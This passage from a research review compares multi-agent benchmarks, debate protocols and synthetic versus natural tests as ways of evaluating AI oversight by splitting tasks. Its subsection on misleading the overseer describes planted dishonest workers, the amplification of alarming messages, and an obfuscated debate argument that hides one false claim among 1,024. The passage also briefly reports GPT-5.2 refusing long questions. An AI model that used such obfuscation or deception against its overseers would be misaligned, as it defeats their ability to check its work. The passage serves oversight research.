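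Liu and colleagues used message logs to classify the failures in about 300 runs, around half of which had succeeded. In 29% of the runs, an agent had all the data but calculated the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 37%, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough others, and in 30% they failed to agree. These problems often occurred together.

One agent in a group of 100 answered 208 instead of 114 after hearing from only 28 others. Another group of 100 had to calculate a checksum, which amounts to finding the parity of several columns of bits, and submitted twelve different answers. Parity is easy to divide among agents, but a single missing report makes the result wrong about half the time.

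Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. The amount of data grows with the number of agents, so the table compares each group with one agent that received the same total input. All figures are success rates for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Input size | Aggregation: one agent | Aggregation: group | All-to-all: one agent | All-to-all: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for 2 agents | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
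| Data for 10 agents | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| Data for 50 agents | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Data for 100 agents | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that performance collapses because the agents must coordinate, not because the tasks are difficult. This is only partly true for aggregation tasks. From the smallest input to the largest, the group's success rate fell by 72 percentage points, but the single agent's fell by 77 points with no need to coordinate. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger for all-to-all tasks, where even two agents achieved only about half the success rate of one.

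Because the single agent could see the whole input and the workers could not, the comparison measures how much performance drops when data that one agent could have read is divided among several. It doesn't show whether a group does better than one agent that can read only part of the input, which is the question that matters for very large inputs.

The scoring also makes Silo-Bench harder than most proposals for splitting work, because every agent has to submit the complete answer. In a tree of questions, only the person at the top needs it. If 100 agents have to find the largest number, one agent can collect the answer from 99 messages, but sending it to the others takes another 99.

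Agents often chose a single collector for such tasks without being told to. On all-to-all tasks, choosing a single collector lowered their success rate because the collector received more data than it could handle.

### AgentsNet

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can make choices that fit together, whereas in Silo-Bench they have to find one correct answer. Each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. In one of the five tasks, the agents have to choose a single leader, and in another, each must join a group that none of its neighbours is in. A run counts as solved only if all the agents' choices are consistent.

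Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 80% of the runs with 4 to 16 agents. It solved 99% of the runs in which all agents had to agree on 0 or 1, but only 62% of those in which neighbours had to be in different groups. In networks of 100 agents, the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost none of the tasks.

Grötschla and colleagues found that agents sometimes agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed a plan without telling their neighbours. They also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the network. This is worrying for oversight because one mistaken or dishonest agent could mislead the rest. But no agent holds part of a document or table, so the benchmark provides no evidence about combining scattered information.

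### Results with newer models

The models tested in Silo-Bench and AgentsNet date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models are much stronger. Sandlund mentions that OpenAI has since trained models to work in groups and used 10,000 agents to solve Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. To measure how much dividing the work contributed to such a success, one would have to compare the group with a single agent given the same computing time.

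Newer models also seem to share information more readily. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent had to predict the values of its own mathematical functions. Some groups had a message board, and the agents used it even though the instructions mentioned it without asking them to. However, the agents did not have to combine scattered facts into one answer. Sharing is less reliable when they do. In the hidden-profile experiments by Imel and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rarely stated its private facts in full.

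Sandlund's experiments from October 2026 test splitting more directly. The models could not write code, but they had one tool for reading a range of tokens and another for starting a fresh copy of themselves with written instructions. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 used the second tool only occasionally. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document even though it exceeded their limit, and sometimes they passed the original question to the copies unchanged, which doesn't work for questions such as finding the second smallest number. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned ranges of the document to its copies, but it started so many that it used up $300 on a test of 100 questions, and its counts were still too high.

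Sandlund then trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on demonstrations of good splits. For counting, it learned to give each half of its range to a copy of itself until the pieces were small enough to read. For chains, it learned to read one slice, update its notes and pass them to a copy that continued with the rest. No copy could use more than 8,000 tokens of context.

The small trained model scored 56.1% on OOLONG-synth at 80,000 tokens and 47.0% at 320,000. GPT-5.4, which read the whole document, scored 53.9% and 47.9%. At 160,000 tokens, the small model was 9 points behind. With 30 questions per length, none of these differences is clearly meaningful. The small model therefore roughly matched a much stronger one, even though it was trained on documents of no more than 14,000 tokens. Neither model did well, and Sandlund attributes the small model's losses to mistakes in labelling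 the texts and merging the counts.

Long chains also remained difficult. On RULER's variable-tracking task, the trained model scored 100% up to 40,000 tokens but only 64% at 320,000. At that length, the notes pass through at least 40 copies of the model. If each copy kept 99% of what it received, only about 67% would survive, so a small loss at each step could explain the decline. The same model scored perfectly at every length when finding single planted items, a task in which the number of copies doesn't matter.

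### Who works out the split

Ought mainly asked whether participants who each see only a little of a problem can find the right way to divide it. Most of these experiments give the models a lot of help with the division. Song and colleagues designed the split themselves, Sandlund's model had learned three patterns from demonstrations, and the agents in Silo-Bench received hints about the structure of each task. When GPT-5 ran as a recursive language model, its instructions included worked examples. Zhang and colleagues varied these examples and found that including them improved GPT-5's first attempt at a split and its final score, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

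Zhang and colleagues also tested such help on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, as a recursive language model, and as a recursive language model with hints about how to divide the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each setup solved.

| System | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
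| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did far worse as a recursive model than alone, but slightly better than alone once it had the hints. It could carry out a good way to divide the task that it had not found without help. The large gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret, because a program can search through chess moves or possible solutions to a logic puzzle without delegating anything.

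An experimenter could separate these abilities by running the same instances under four conditions. In the first, one model reads everything. In the second, the same model can use code but not calls. In the third, a group of workers receives a split that the experimenter knows to be good, and in the fourth, another group has to find its own. If workers succeed in the third condition but fail in the fourth, they can handle the pieces but cannot work out what the pieces should be. However, if the task is so familiar that the model already knows the standard split, the fourth condition hardly differs from the third.

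## The objection that these tasks test contrived structure

GPT-5.2 could carry out a good split that it had not found by itself, but somebody had to write the hints. Critics of synthetic tasks see a general problem here. They doubt that a group's performance on such tasks predicts how well splitting would work for oversight, for four reasons:

1. The person who builds a synthetic task already knows how to split it, whereas finding the split is the hard part of a real problem.
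2. Every step has an answer that a program can check, whereas overseers have to interpret evidence, weigh it and make value judgments.
3. Nobody involved in the task is trying to mislead the overseer.
4. Scores on synthetic tasks do not carry over to natural ones.

### The builder already knows how to split the task

Christiano and colleagues concede that this objection applies to their own experiments. They used a program they had written to split every question, so the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The results also don't show whether a model could learn the messier splits that real tasks would require.

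The researchers also used their knowledge of the right split to choose the training questions. To find where 50 steps through a permutation lead, the splitting program needs answers for 25, 12, 6 and 3 steps, so the model has to train on questions of all these lengths. If the researchers had drawn the number of steps evenly from 2 to 63, only 3% of the questions would have been about two or three steps, although all the longer ones depend on these. Instead, they gave each of the five levels of splitting 20% of the questions, which they could do because they knew every sub-question in advance. They write that in a more realistic setting, the designer of the system would have to put together a suitable range of questions.

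The argument that real problems are hard to split draws on experience in companies. Businesses have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work into small independent pieces, but critics argue that they still do it poorly. Suppose a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve works on a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Neither can tell which details matter to the other, so someone with both kinds of knowledge would probably write a better contract. Similarly, in engineering, changing an algorithm may be the best way to fix a fault in a laser, but only someone who understands both would notice this.

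Both sides agree that some work, such as assembly-line manufacturing, splits well. They disagree about whether nearly all of a large problem does, which matters because the pieces need splitting again at every level. Suppose a question is split into three, and each resulting question is split the same way, for five levels of splitting. That takes 121 splits. If each split independently has a 98% chance of preserving everything important, the chance that all 121 do is only about 9%.

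Defenders of factored cognition reply that companies are a misleading comparison because many of their inefficiencies come from employees' conflicting interests, whereas copies of one model could all work toward the same goal. But agents can share a goal without knowing what the others know. In the hidden-profile experiments, agents with no reason to compete rarely mentioned the facts that only they had, which supports the critics.

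The same experiments give more support to a second reply. Developers can work out one good method and give it to any number of copies of a model, whereas a company has to teach its methods to each new employee. When every agent had to reveal all its facts first, GPT-4.1's groups went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. But someone had to think of that rule, and it would be impractical if each agent held a thousand pages.

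Defenders also point out that after 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per question, the model approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ participants, far more than any company employs. Critics answer that organisations tend to work worse as they grow. Experience with companies cannot show what would happen at such sizes.

Christiano and colleagues set a lower standard for success than the critics do. A group of copies of a model only has to do somewhat better than one copy, because the next model learns from the group and the process repeats. Ten copies that together do 10% better than one are enough to train on, even if the collaboration is wasteful. The copies can also work one after another, so the work doesn't have to happen in parallel.

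How much these small gains add up to depends on how much each new model loses when it imitates the group. If performance rose by 10% in every round and imitation lost nothing, performance would be almost eleven times as high after 25 rounds. If imitation lost 5% each time, performance would be three times as high, and if it lost 10%, performance would fall by about a fifth. The experiments on permutations and graphs showed that losses can stay small when a program splits the questions perfectly, but they didn't show how large the losses would be when humans split them.

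The two standards suit different questions. If a group comparing two designs for a building forgets a consideration, its answer is usually somewhat worse but still useful. If a group searching a network for an intruder misses one connection between two log files, its whole answer can be wrong.

The objection also doesn't apply to every synthetic task. A generator can build a scheduling problem for 60 exams around a valid timetable without supplying a quick method for finding one, so its builder has no split to reveal. For tasks with a known split, an experimenter can withhold it and measure how performance changes, as with the hints for GPT-5.2. The large drop in mathematics without hints supports the critics' view that finding the split is hard, but it also shows that a synthetic task can measure that difficulty if the model doesn't already know the standard split.

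### Every step has an answer that a program can check

Christiano and colleagues illustrate realistic splitting with a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The overseer asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness leads to others about who would be served badly, how many people would travel, and how often trains would be late, and the question about cost leads to others about construction, maintenance, disruption during the work, and effects on the landscape.

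Some of these questions end in facts that someone can look up, such as the interest rate on a loan, and others in value judgments, such as how much weight to give costs that arise decades from now. To combine the answers, the overseer also has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to compare different benefits.

Suppose design A saves commuters 6,000 hours a day, while design B saves them only 4,500 but lets 2,000 people without cars reach a hospital. If hospital access for one person is worth half an hour of commuting time, A is better, by 6,000 to 5,500, but if it is worth a full hour, B is better, by 6,500 to 6,000. The workers can get every figure right without settling which design is better. In the task about red beads, by contrast, it follows from the question that the aggregator should add the counts.

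An experimenter can restore an exact answer by stating the weights in the instructions, for example that access to a hospital counts as 45 minutes. The task then tests whether the values at the top of a tree reach the workers at the bottom intact, which oversight requires. A worker who doesn't know the weights might leave hospital access out of a report about journey times. But the task no longer tests whether anyone can work out what the weights should be.

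Christiano and colleagues hope that a model would learn such value judgments from the overseer while it learns to answer questions. They also point out that if there were an external measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose a split, because an AI system could search for whatever method scored best. Synthetic tasks always have such a measure, so they test splitting on questions for which developers could do without it. None of the successes therefore happened where the method would be indispensable. This doesn't invalidate the results, since experimenters can hide the answers from the group and use them only for scoring.

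Tasks without exact answers are hard to score reliably. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a collection of long-input tests for language models, includes summarizing novels and legal cases. ROUGE, a common automatic measure, compares the words of a summary with those of a reference text. It gave 12.3 points to a summary that repeated one sentence about grammar hundreds of times, compared with an average of about 17 for GPT-4o's summaries of novels.

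Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o break the reference summary into separate claims and check whether the new summary supported each one. To test this judge, they compared 50 of its decisions on each of the two collections with human decisions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for the novels and 0.72 for the legal cases. If GPT-4o and the people each accept half the claims, a kappa of 0.76 means they agree 88% of the time.

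Errors at this rate make experiments on splitting less sensitive. If the judge wrongly reverses 12% of all decisions at random, a true difference of 10 points between a group and a single model shrinks to 7.6 points. The errors may not be random, however. Yen and colleagues found that most disagreements concerned claims that a summary supported only in part, for example because it omitted the name of a judge or government department. GPT-4o was more lenient about such omissions than people. Tasks with exact answers avoid this problem, but only by excluding cases on which reasonable readers differ.

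### Nobody tries to mislead the overseer

Workers who count spam or follow pointers may make mistakes, but none of them is trying to make the group fail. Developers who oversee a capable AI system cannot assume the same of it, because it might have goals of its own. The agents in AgentsNet had no incentive to lie, but they still tended to accept false claims from their neighbours.

An experimenter can easily add a liar to a synthetic task, for example by secretly instructing one of ten workers to report too few spam messages. The aggregator cannot detect this from the reports alone, but if two workers read each share, the false count conflicts with an honest one. This check doubles the reading and fails if both readers of a share are copies of the same dishonest model.

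Misleading messages can also spread even when no one lies. Suppose 10,000 workers report to 100 aggregators, and one report in a thousand is mistaken but alarming. If each aggregator can forward only one of its 100 reports and always prefers an alarming one, about 9.5% of the forwarded reports will be alarming, compared with 0.1% of the originals. Selection at each level favours messages that people want to pass on, whether or not they are true. A generator could plant such messages and track how far they spread.

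Debate lets an opponent expose deliberate lies. In the example about counting primes, Bob can expose Alice's false total because he can count the primes in either half himself. The method fails if he knows that Alice's conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake. Debate researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,024 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,024 claims is false. Bob can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but his test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice may not know which claim is false either.

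If Bob has to name the false claim, he can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A judge who checks any single range will almost certainly find nothing wrong. To the judge, the debate looks the same as one in which Alice is right about everything and Bob objects without cause. In this example, the judge could run the quick test too. An argument about economic policy may have no such test, and Bob may have only a well-founded suspicion.

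This is a synthetic task. The generator chose the two primes, so the experimenter can tell which of the 1,024 claims is false, even though neither debater knows. An experimenter could use such numbers to check whether a debate protocol lets a dishonest debater win. Synthetic tasks can therefore include an opponent, although most existing ones don't.

Prover–estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, tries to solve the problem by changing Bob's job. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but instead of having to name a false one, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one and argue that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If an argument is obfuscated, Alice doesn't know where Bob's estimates are wrong, so she cannot exploit her advantage.

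The guarantee that an honest Alice can win depends on her argument being stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates hardly change the conclusion. Many arguments are not stable. If a conclusion requires 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is 37% likely. If each step is instead 99.5% likely, a difference Bob could hardly notice in any one step, the conclusion is 61% likely.

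Tasks in which one error flips the answer are extreme cases of such instability. If 100 workers each report whether their share of a bit string has an odd number of 1s, and each is right 99% of the time, the combined parity is right 57% of the time. At 99.9% it is right 91% of the time. The stability requirement therefore excludes parity, so a failure on parity would not count against the protocol. A majority question with a clear margin is much more suitable, because if 70 of 100 considerations favour a plan, a few wrong estimates do not change the conclusion.

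Parity is also a poor model of obfuscation, because its errors are easy to trace. Anyone with access to the string can recount each worker's share and find the wrong report. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can locate with the time and computing power they have. An experimenter studying obfuscation needs a task whose individual steps are hard to check, rather than one in which a single mistake has large consequences.

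### Whether scores carry over

Yen and colleagues tested the link between synthetic and natural tasks with 35 models that had been trained to follow instructions. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, they ranked the models on each task and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models have the same score, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tasks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one task and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

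None of the synthetic tasks had an average correlation above 0.8 with the natural ones. The original needle task, which uses unrelated essays as filler, did not correlate above 0.8 with any natural category. The average score on RULER stayed below 0.85. Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks predict performance in real applications poorly.

The figures do not fully support this conclusion. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means the synthetic task ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 80% of the time. With 35 models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.63 to 0.90, so small differences between tasks' correlations mean little. A correlation can also be high because stronger models do better at everything, whether or not the two tasks require the same skill.

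The more complex synthetic tasks and those with more distracting text predicted natural performance better. Of the four that did relatively well, two require the model to find a number or a random identifier among many similar decoys, one requires it to find several values for one key, and one requires it to look up a random key in a long list of pairs. Part of the reason is that decoys spread the scores out, whereas most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the original needle task, so it could not be used to rank them.

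The best predictors were questions that a model had to answer from a large set of Wikipedia passages. A program builds each input by combining a passage that contains the answer with others that a search system retrieved for the question but that don't contain it. The texts and questions are natural, but the experimenter keeps much of the control that a synthetic task offers, because they can set the input's length and place the relevant passage anywhere in it.

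Performance on one natural task does not reliably predict performance on another either. Yen and colleagues found that scores on two kinds of task, answering questions with citations and learning to classify texts from many examples, had low correlations with scores on other categories. Models that gave correct answers did not always give correct citations. A critic who rejects artificial tasks because they transfer poorly should therefore be equally wary of generalising from any single natural test.

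*MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for models that read images as well as text. Across 46 models, scores on questions about long documents were the best predictor of performance in other categories, ahead of scores on needle tasks. Among the needle tasks, however, simple retrieval was a better predictor than counting or reasoning, the opposite of the pattern in *HELMET*.

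Models with similar scores on needle tasks can score very differently on other tasks. At 128,000 tokens, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma3-27B all averaged between 41.6% and 44.6% on the needle tasks, but they scored 8.5%, 41.2% and 73.8%, respectively, on classifying photographs based on several hundred examples.

A task can also be so hard that scores on it don't predict performance on other tasks. *LongBench* (2023) includes a passage-counting task whose scores correlated with those of almost no other task. The models were nearly guessing, so their ranking was mostly chance. Making a task more complex therefore improves it as a test only if some models can still do it.

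*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) compares scores on several synthetic tests with the average score on natural benchmarks. The last column of the table estimates how often each test would rank two models correctly if scores were normally distributed.

| Synthetic test | Correlation with natural average | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-synth | 0.17 | 56% |
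| GSM-Infinite, generated mathematics problems | 0.70 | 75% |
| The paper's own test of calculation | 0.94 | 90% |
| The paper's own test of resisting distraction | 0.94 | 90% |
| The paper's own needle test | 0.95 | 90% |

The high figures show that synthetic tests can rank models in almost the same order as natural benchmarks do. They conflict with the weak results for the original needle task in *HELMET*, so the details of a test matter more than its general type. The three best tests were compared with natural benchmarks chosen by their own designers, which may have raised their figures. A comparison with benchmarks chosen by someone else would be stronger evidence.

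OOLONG-synth's 0.17 is barely better than chance, although it depends on the whole input more than the other tests do. One possible reason is that its scores reflect more than the ability to combine information. GPT-5.2 refused most of the longest questions, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of tokens before answering. Neither problem necessarily occurs when a question is about one paragraph of a long report.

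The natural benchmarks may also explain the low correlation. Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 natural questions, and the median one required less than 1% of the text. If the benchmarks behind the natural average are similar, they mostly measure whether a model can find and use a few passages. A needle test would then predict scores on them well and a counting test would predict them badly, even if the counting test perfectly predicted performance on questions about a whole archive. So the low correlation is good evidence that OOLONG-synth doesn't predict performance on ordinary long-document work, but weak evidence about oversight tasks that require nearly all of the text.

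All these studies also compare single models that read the whole input. They do not show whether a group that does well when beads or pointers are divided among its members would also do well when a legal case is divided among them.

Training experiments can test transfer more directly than correlations, because the experimenter changes one thing and observes the effect. If training a model on a synthetic task improves its performance on natural tasks, general ability cannot explain the improvement. Sandlund's small model trained on short documents and then roughly matched GPT-5.4 on much longer OOLONG-synth inputs. This is only partial evidence, because OOLONG-synth's questions are synthetic, so the result mainly shows transfer to longer inputs and other counting tasks.

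Transfer can fail even between two artificial tasks. For example, transformers trained on random graphs relied on a shortcut that didn't work for separate chains. A gain on a natural task after synthetic training would be more convincing if the experimenter also checked for such shortcuts.

### When failure on an easy task is informative

Someone who accepts all four criticisms can still argue that synthetic tasks are useful, because failing them is informative even if passing them is not. A group that cannot add up red beads is unlikely to be able to combine evidence of fraud from a thousand emails, which also requires accurate reports, along with much else.

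The argument depends on how rarely a capable group fails the easy task. Suppose half of all groups are capable of a certain kind of oversight, and that 95% of these groups pass the easy task, compared with 60% of the others. The table shows the probability that a group is capable given its result, and how that probability changes if only 70% of capable groups pass, for example because the required answer format confuses them.

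| Capable groups that pass | Capable, given a pass | Capable, given a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 61% | 11% |
| 70% | 54% | 43% |

In the first case, a pass barely changes the initial estimate of 50%, while a failure is strong evidence against the group. In the second, neither result changes the estimate much. The defence therefore does not hold when something other than a lack of the relevant ability often causes failure.

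Yen and colleagues published scores for 22 models given 128,000 tokens of input, which provide a test of the objection. On the synthetic tasks, which required models to recall planted items, seven models scored at most 50.1% and the other fifteen scored at least 73.5%. The next table shows how the two groups did on natural tasks.

| Natural task | Weak recall: median (range) | Strong recall: median (range) |
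|---|---|---|
| Answers from retrieved passages | 43.0 (33.8–46.7) | 62.0 (38.1–71.1) |
| Questions about long documents | 27.5 (22.5–38.9) | 52.0 (12.6–62.0) |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 5.8 (0.0–24.5) | 24.8 (7.2–59.7) |
| Answers with citations | 1.6 (0.4–8.0) | 10.9 (1.2–44.3) |
| Learning from many examples | 79.6 (73.2–84.4) | 81.2 (28.1–91.0) |

The results for citations fit the defence well, since failure at recall predicted failure with citations but success at recall predicted very little. No model with weak recall scored above 8.0 for answers with citations, whereas those with strong recall ranged from 1.2 to 44.3. ProLong, an open model, recalled 98.8% of the planted items but scored only 1.4.

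The defence fails for learning from examples. All seven models with weak recall scored above 73, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, which recalled 91.2% of the planted items, scored 28.1. A model can apparently learn a classification from thousands of examples without being able to retrieve any particular one. Failure on an easy task is therefore informative only if the harder task requires the same ability, and intuition about whether it does can be wrong.

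Even when both tasks seem to require the same ability, a model can fail the easy one for another reason, so judging it by that task alone can mean rejecting a strong model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the strongest models available at the time, but at 128,000 tokens it scored 36.2% on the original needle task, about the same as Qwen2-57B's 36.0%. On answering from retrieved passages and ranking passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71.1 and 59.7, the best results of all 22 models in the published comparison, while Qwen2-57B scored 12.7 and 0.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro also averaged 91.0% on the other recall tasks.

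The wording of the prompt can also cause failures. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o found 99.3% of random keys in a long list when it received only the instructions, but 36.7% after Yen and colleagues added two worked examples. Most other models did as well or better with the examples.

The rules of discussion matter as much for a group of workers as the prompt does for a single model. If a group fails in an open discussion but succeeds when everyone reveals their facts first, the failure does not show that the group cannot combine evidence. It counts against one way of organising the work, and an experimenter would have to try several before concluding that splitting the task among workers is ineffective.

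Some synthetic tasks also require more precision than oversight may need. A group whose count of 5,000 messages is off by seven scores only 0.13 out of 1 on OOLONG-synth and would answer a parity question incorrectly. An overseer who wants to know whether spam is increasing could still use that count. In this case, the synthetic task looks easy but is harder than the real one, so failing it is no evidence that the group would fail at the real one.

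An experimenter can rule out several of these explanations by giving the same instances to one worker who sees the whole input. In Silo-Bench, a single agent with all the data succeeded on the smallest all-to-all tasks about twice as often as two agents with half the data each. The model could therefore do most of those tasks, and the answer format was not an obstacle, so most of the difference must come from dividing the data or from how the agents exchanged it.

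## Tasks that keep a known answer but require judgment

Critics object that every step in a synthetic task has an answer that a program can check. Some researchers have therefore built tasks that use some real-world material but still have a known answer. The table describes four such designs.

| Design | Natural part | Artificial part | How the experimenter knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game transcripts | Unscripted conversation | Questions written from templates | Fans counted the events by hand |
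| Renamed worlds | Facts from a public database and the links between them | Names, dates and wording | The answer follows from the facts behind the documents |
| Planted flaws | Documents that people wrote for their own purposes | A few altered passages | The experimenter made the alterations |
| Arguments about film reviews | The reviews | Claims about them and short arguments | An expert read the whole review |

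The more a task depends on interpreting natural text, the less certain its answer usually is.

### Dice rolls counted by fans

OOLONG-real, the second part of the OOLONG benchmark, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for four to five hours per episode. The players roll dice to find out whether their characters' actions succeed. A fan project, CritRoleStats, recorded the rolls and spells in each episode by hand. Bertsch and colleagues used these records to answer questions such as how many times the players rolled a 20 or which spell each character cast first.

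Counting rolls takes some interpretation. In one scene, seven players roll to decide who goes first. One of them says 21 and then corrects it to 22, and the game master repeats several of the numbers while sorting them. A reader has to recognise that all these numbers come from only seven rolls. In another scene, a player learns that a bonus doesn't apply, takes back the move and rolls again, so the right total depends on whether the fans counted the withdrawn roll. If a scene like this is split between two workers' windows, the second worker could easily count a repeated number as a new roll.

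The table shows scores under the same partial-credit rule as for OOLONG-synth.

| Model | 55,000 tokens (one episode) | 118,000 tokens | 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |

GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it could search the transcript for keywords and run code for up to five steps than when it read everything. The models could answer few of the questions from memory, although the show and the fans' statistics are public. Bertsch and colleagues asked three models 100 of the questions with the episode numbers but without the transcripts, and the best run got six right.

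Several fans checked the statistics, but Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain. If the fans missed one roll, a model that counted perfectly would score 0.75 instead of 1.

### Real and invented names

A model may also already know facts that the experimenter expects it to find in the documents. Suppose the question is whom the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born is named after. One worker has a page about Reynolds, and another has a page about Vancouver. The experimenter wants them to combine the pages, but either worker could answer "George Vancouver" from memory.

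Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They took 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names and dates consistently. Ryan Reynolds became Derek Veylan, and his birthplace became Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. A language model wrote a page about each person, place or thing, and the researchers then made a second copy of every page with the real names. Both versions require the same reasoning, so the difference in scores measures the advantage of knowing the real world:

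knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without any documents, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names. When they received all the necessary pages among a set of ten, the gap disappeared or reversed. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the text. The gap persisted when the models had to search for the pages themselves, partly because the search tool found fewer of the right pages for questions with invented names.

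In a second task, an agent had to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. Choosing a link requires some judgment about where it might lead, but the experimenter can always tell whether the agent has arrived. When agents saw only the links, GPT-5-mini's success rate was 31.0 percentage points higher with real names, and Gemini's was 20.5 points higher. When agents could also read the text of the pages, these gaps fell to 21.7 and 13.5 points. In 48% of its steps with real names and only the links, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page. For example, one agent looking for Brussels chose a link to Ghent because it knew that Ghent is in Belgium.

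The same comparison could test a group of workers. If the group does well only with real names, the workers may be filling gaps from memory instead of passing on what they read. But a low score with invented names could underestimate how well the group would oversee real work, where background knowledge is useful. Both versions are also a weak test of interpreting what people write, because a language model wrote the pages.

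### Errors planted in research papers

An experimenter can instead change one passage in a human-written document. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. All of them appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the originals.

The researchers made four copies of each paper. They left one unedited and had a language model insert four errors into each of the others, one of each type in the table.

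| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | A typo | Methods and results that don't match | An abstract that contradicts the main text |
| Numbers | A second decimal that differs between abstract and text | Swapped digits | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A wrong sign on a minor term | A wrong operator | An equation whose units make no sense |
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value | A method wrongly attributed to a cited paper | A cited conclusion turned into its opposite |

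Each paper received all twelve combinations across its three edited copies, except one that had too few equations, for a total of 357 errors across all papers. Only some of these errors require a reader to compare distant passages. A typo is visible on its own, but a reader can notice a changed decimal in the abstract only by comparing it with the main text. To find a misquoted value, a reader may have to open another paper.

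Three language models judged whether each review by the twelve AI reviewers had identified the planted errors. The judges' first verdicts were unanimous 93.5% of the time, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the researchers compared the verdicts with a person's for only one paper.

The next table lists some of the reviewers and the percentage of errors each one found. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with equivalent instructions and could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has a separate module for each type of error.

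| Reviewer | Astrophysics: all | Astrophysics: citations | Machine learning: all | Machine learning: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7 | 9.3 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3 | 20.9 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5 | 22.2 | 63.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3 | 18.2 | 81.1 | 57.8 |
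| Skepthical | 70.6 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 53.3 |

Skepthical's clearest advantage was on citations in astrophysics, because it always retrieves the cited papers. Claude Code could have retrieved them too but never did. In machine learning, the models seem to have learned the literature well enough to spot many false citations without looking them up.

Dividing the review among specialists brought little other benefit. With a shorter version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 working alone came within two points of Skepthical's total in both fields. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, which may explain part of its lead over the others. It divides the review by type of error, not by section of the paper, so its results are not evidence about workers with small context windows.

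A model can miss an error that it is able to find. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers, replied without running any checks, and found 28.8% of the errors. With the long instructions, the same model with the same tools wrote 21 programs to check calculations and found 61.0%.

### Flaws that nobody planted

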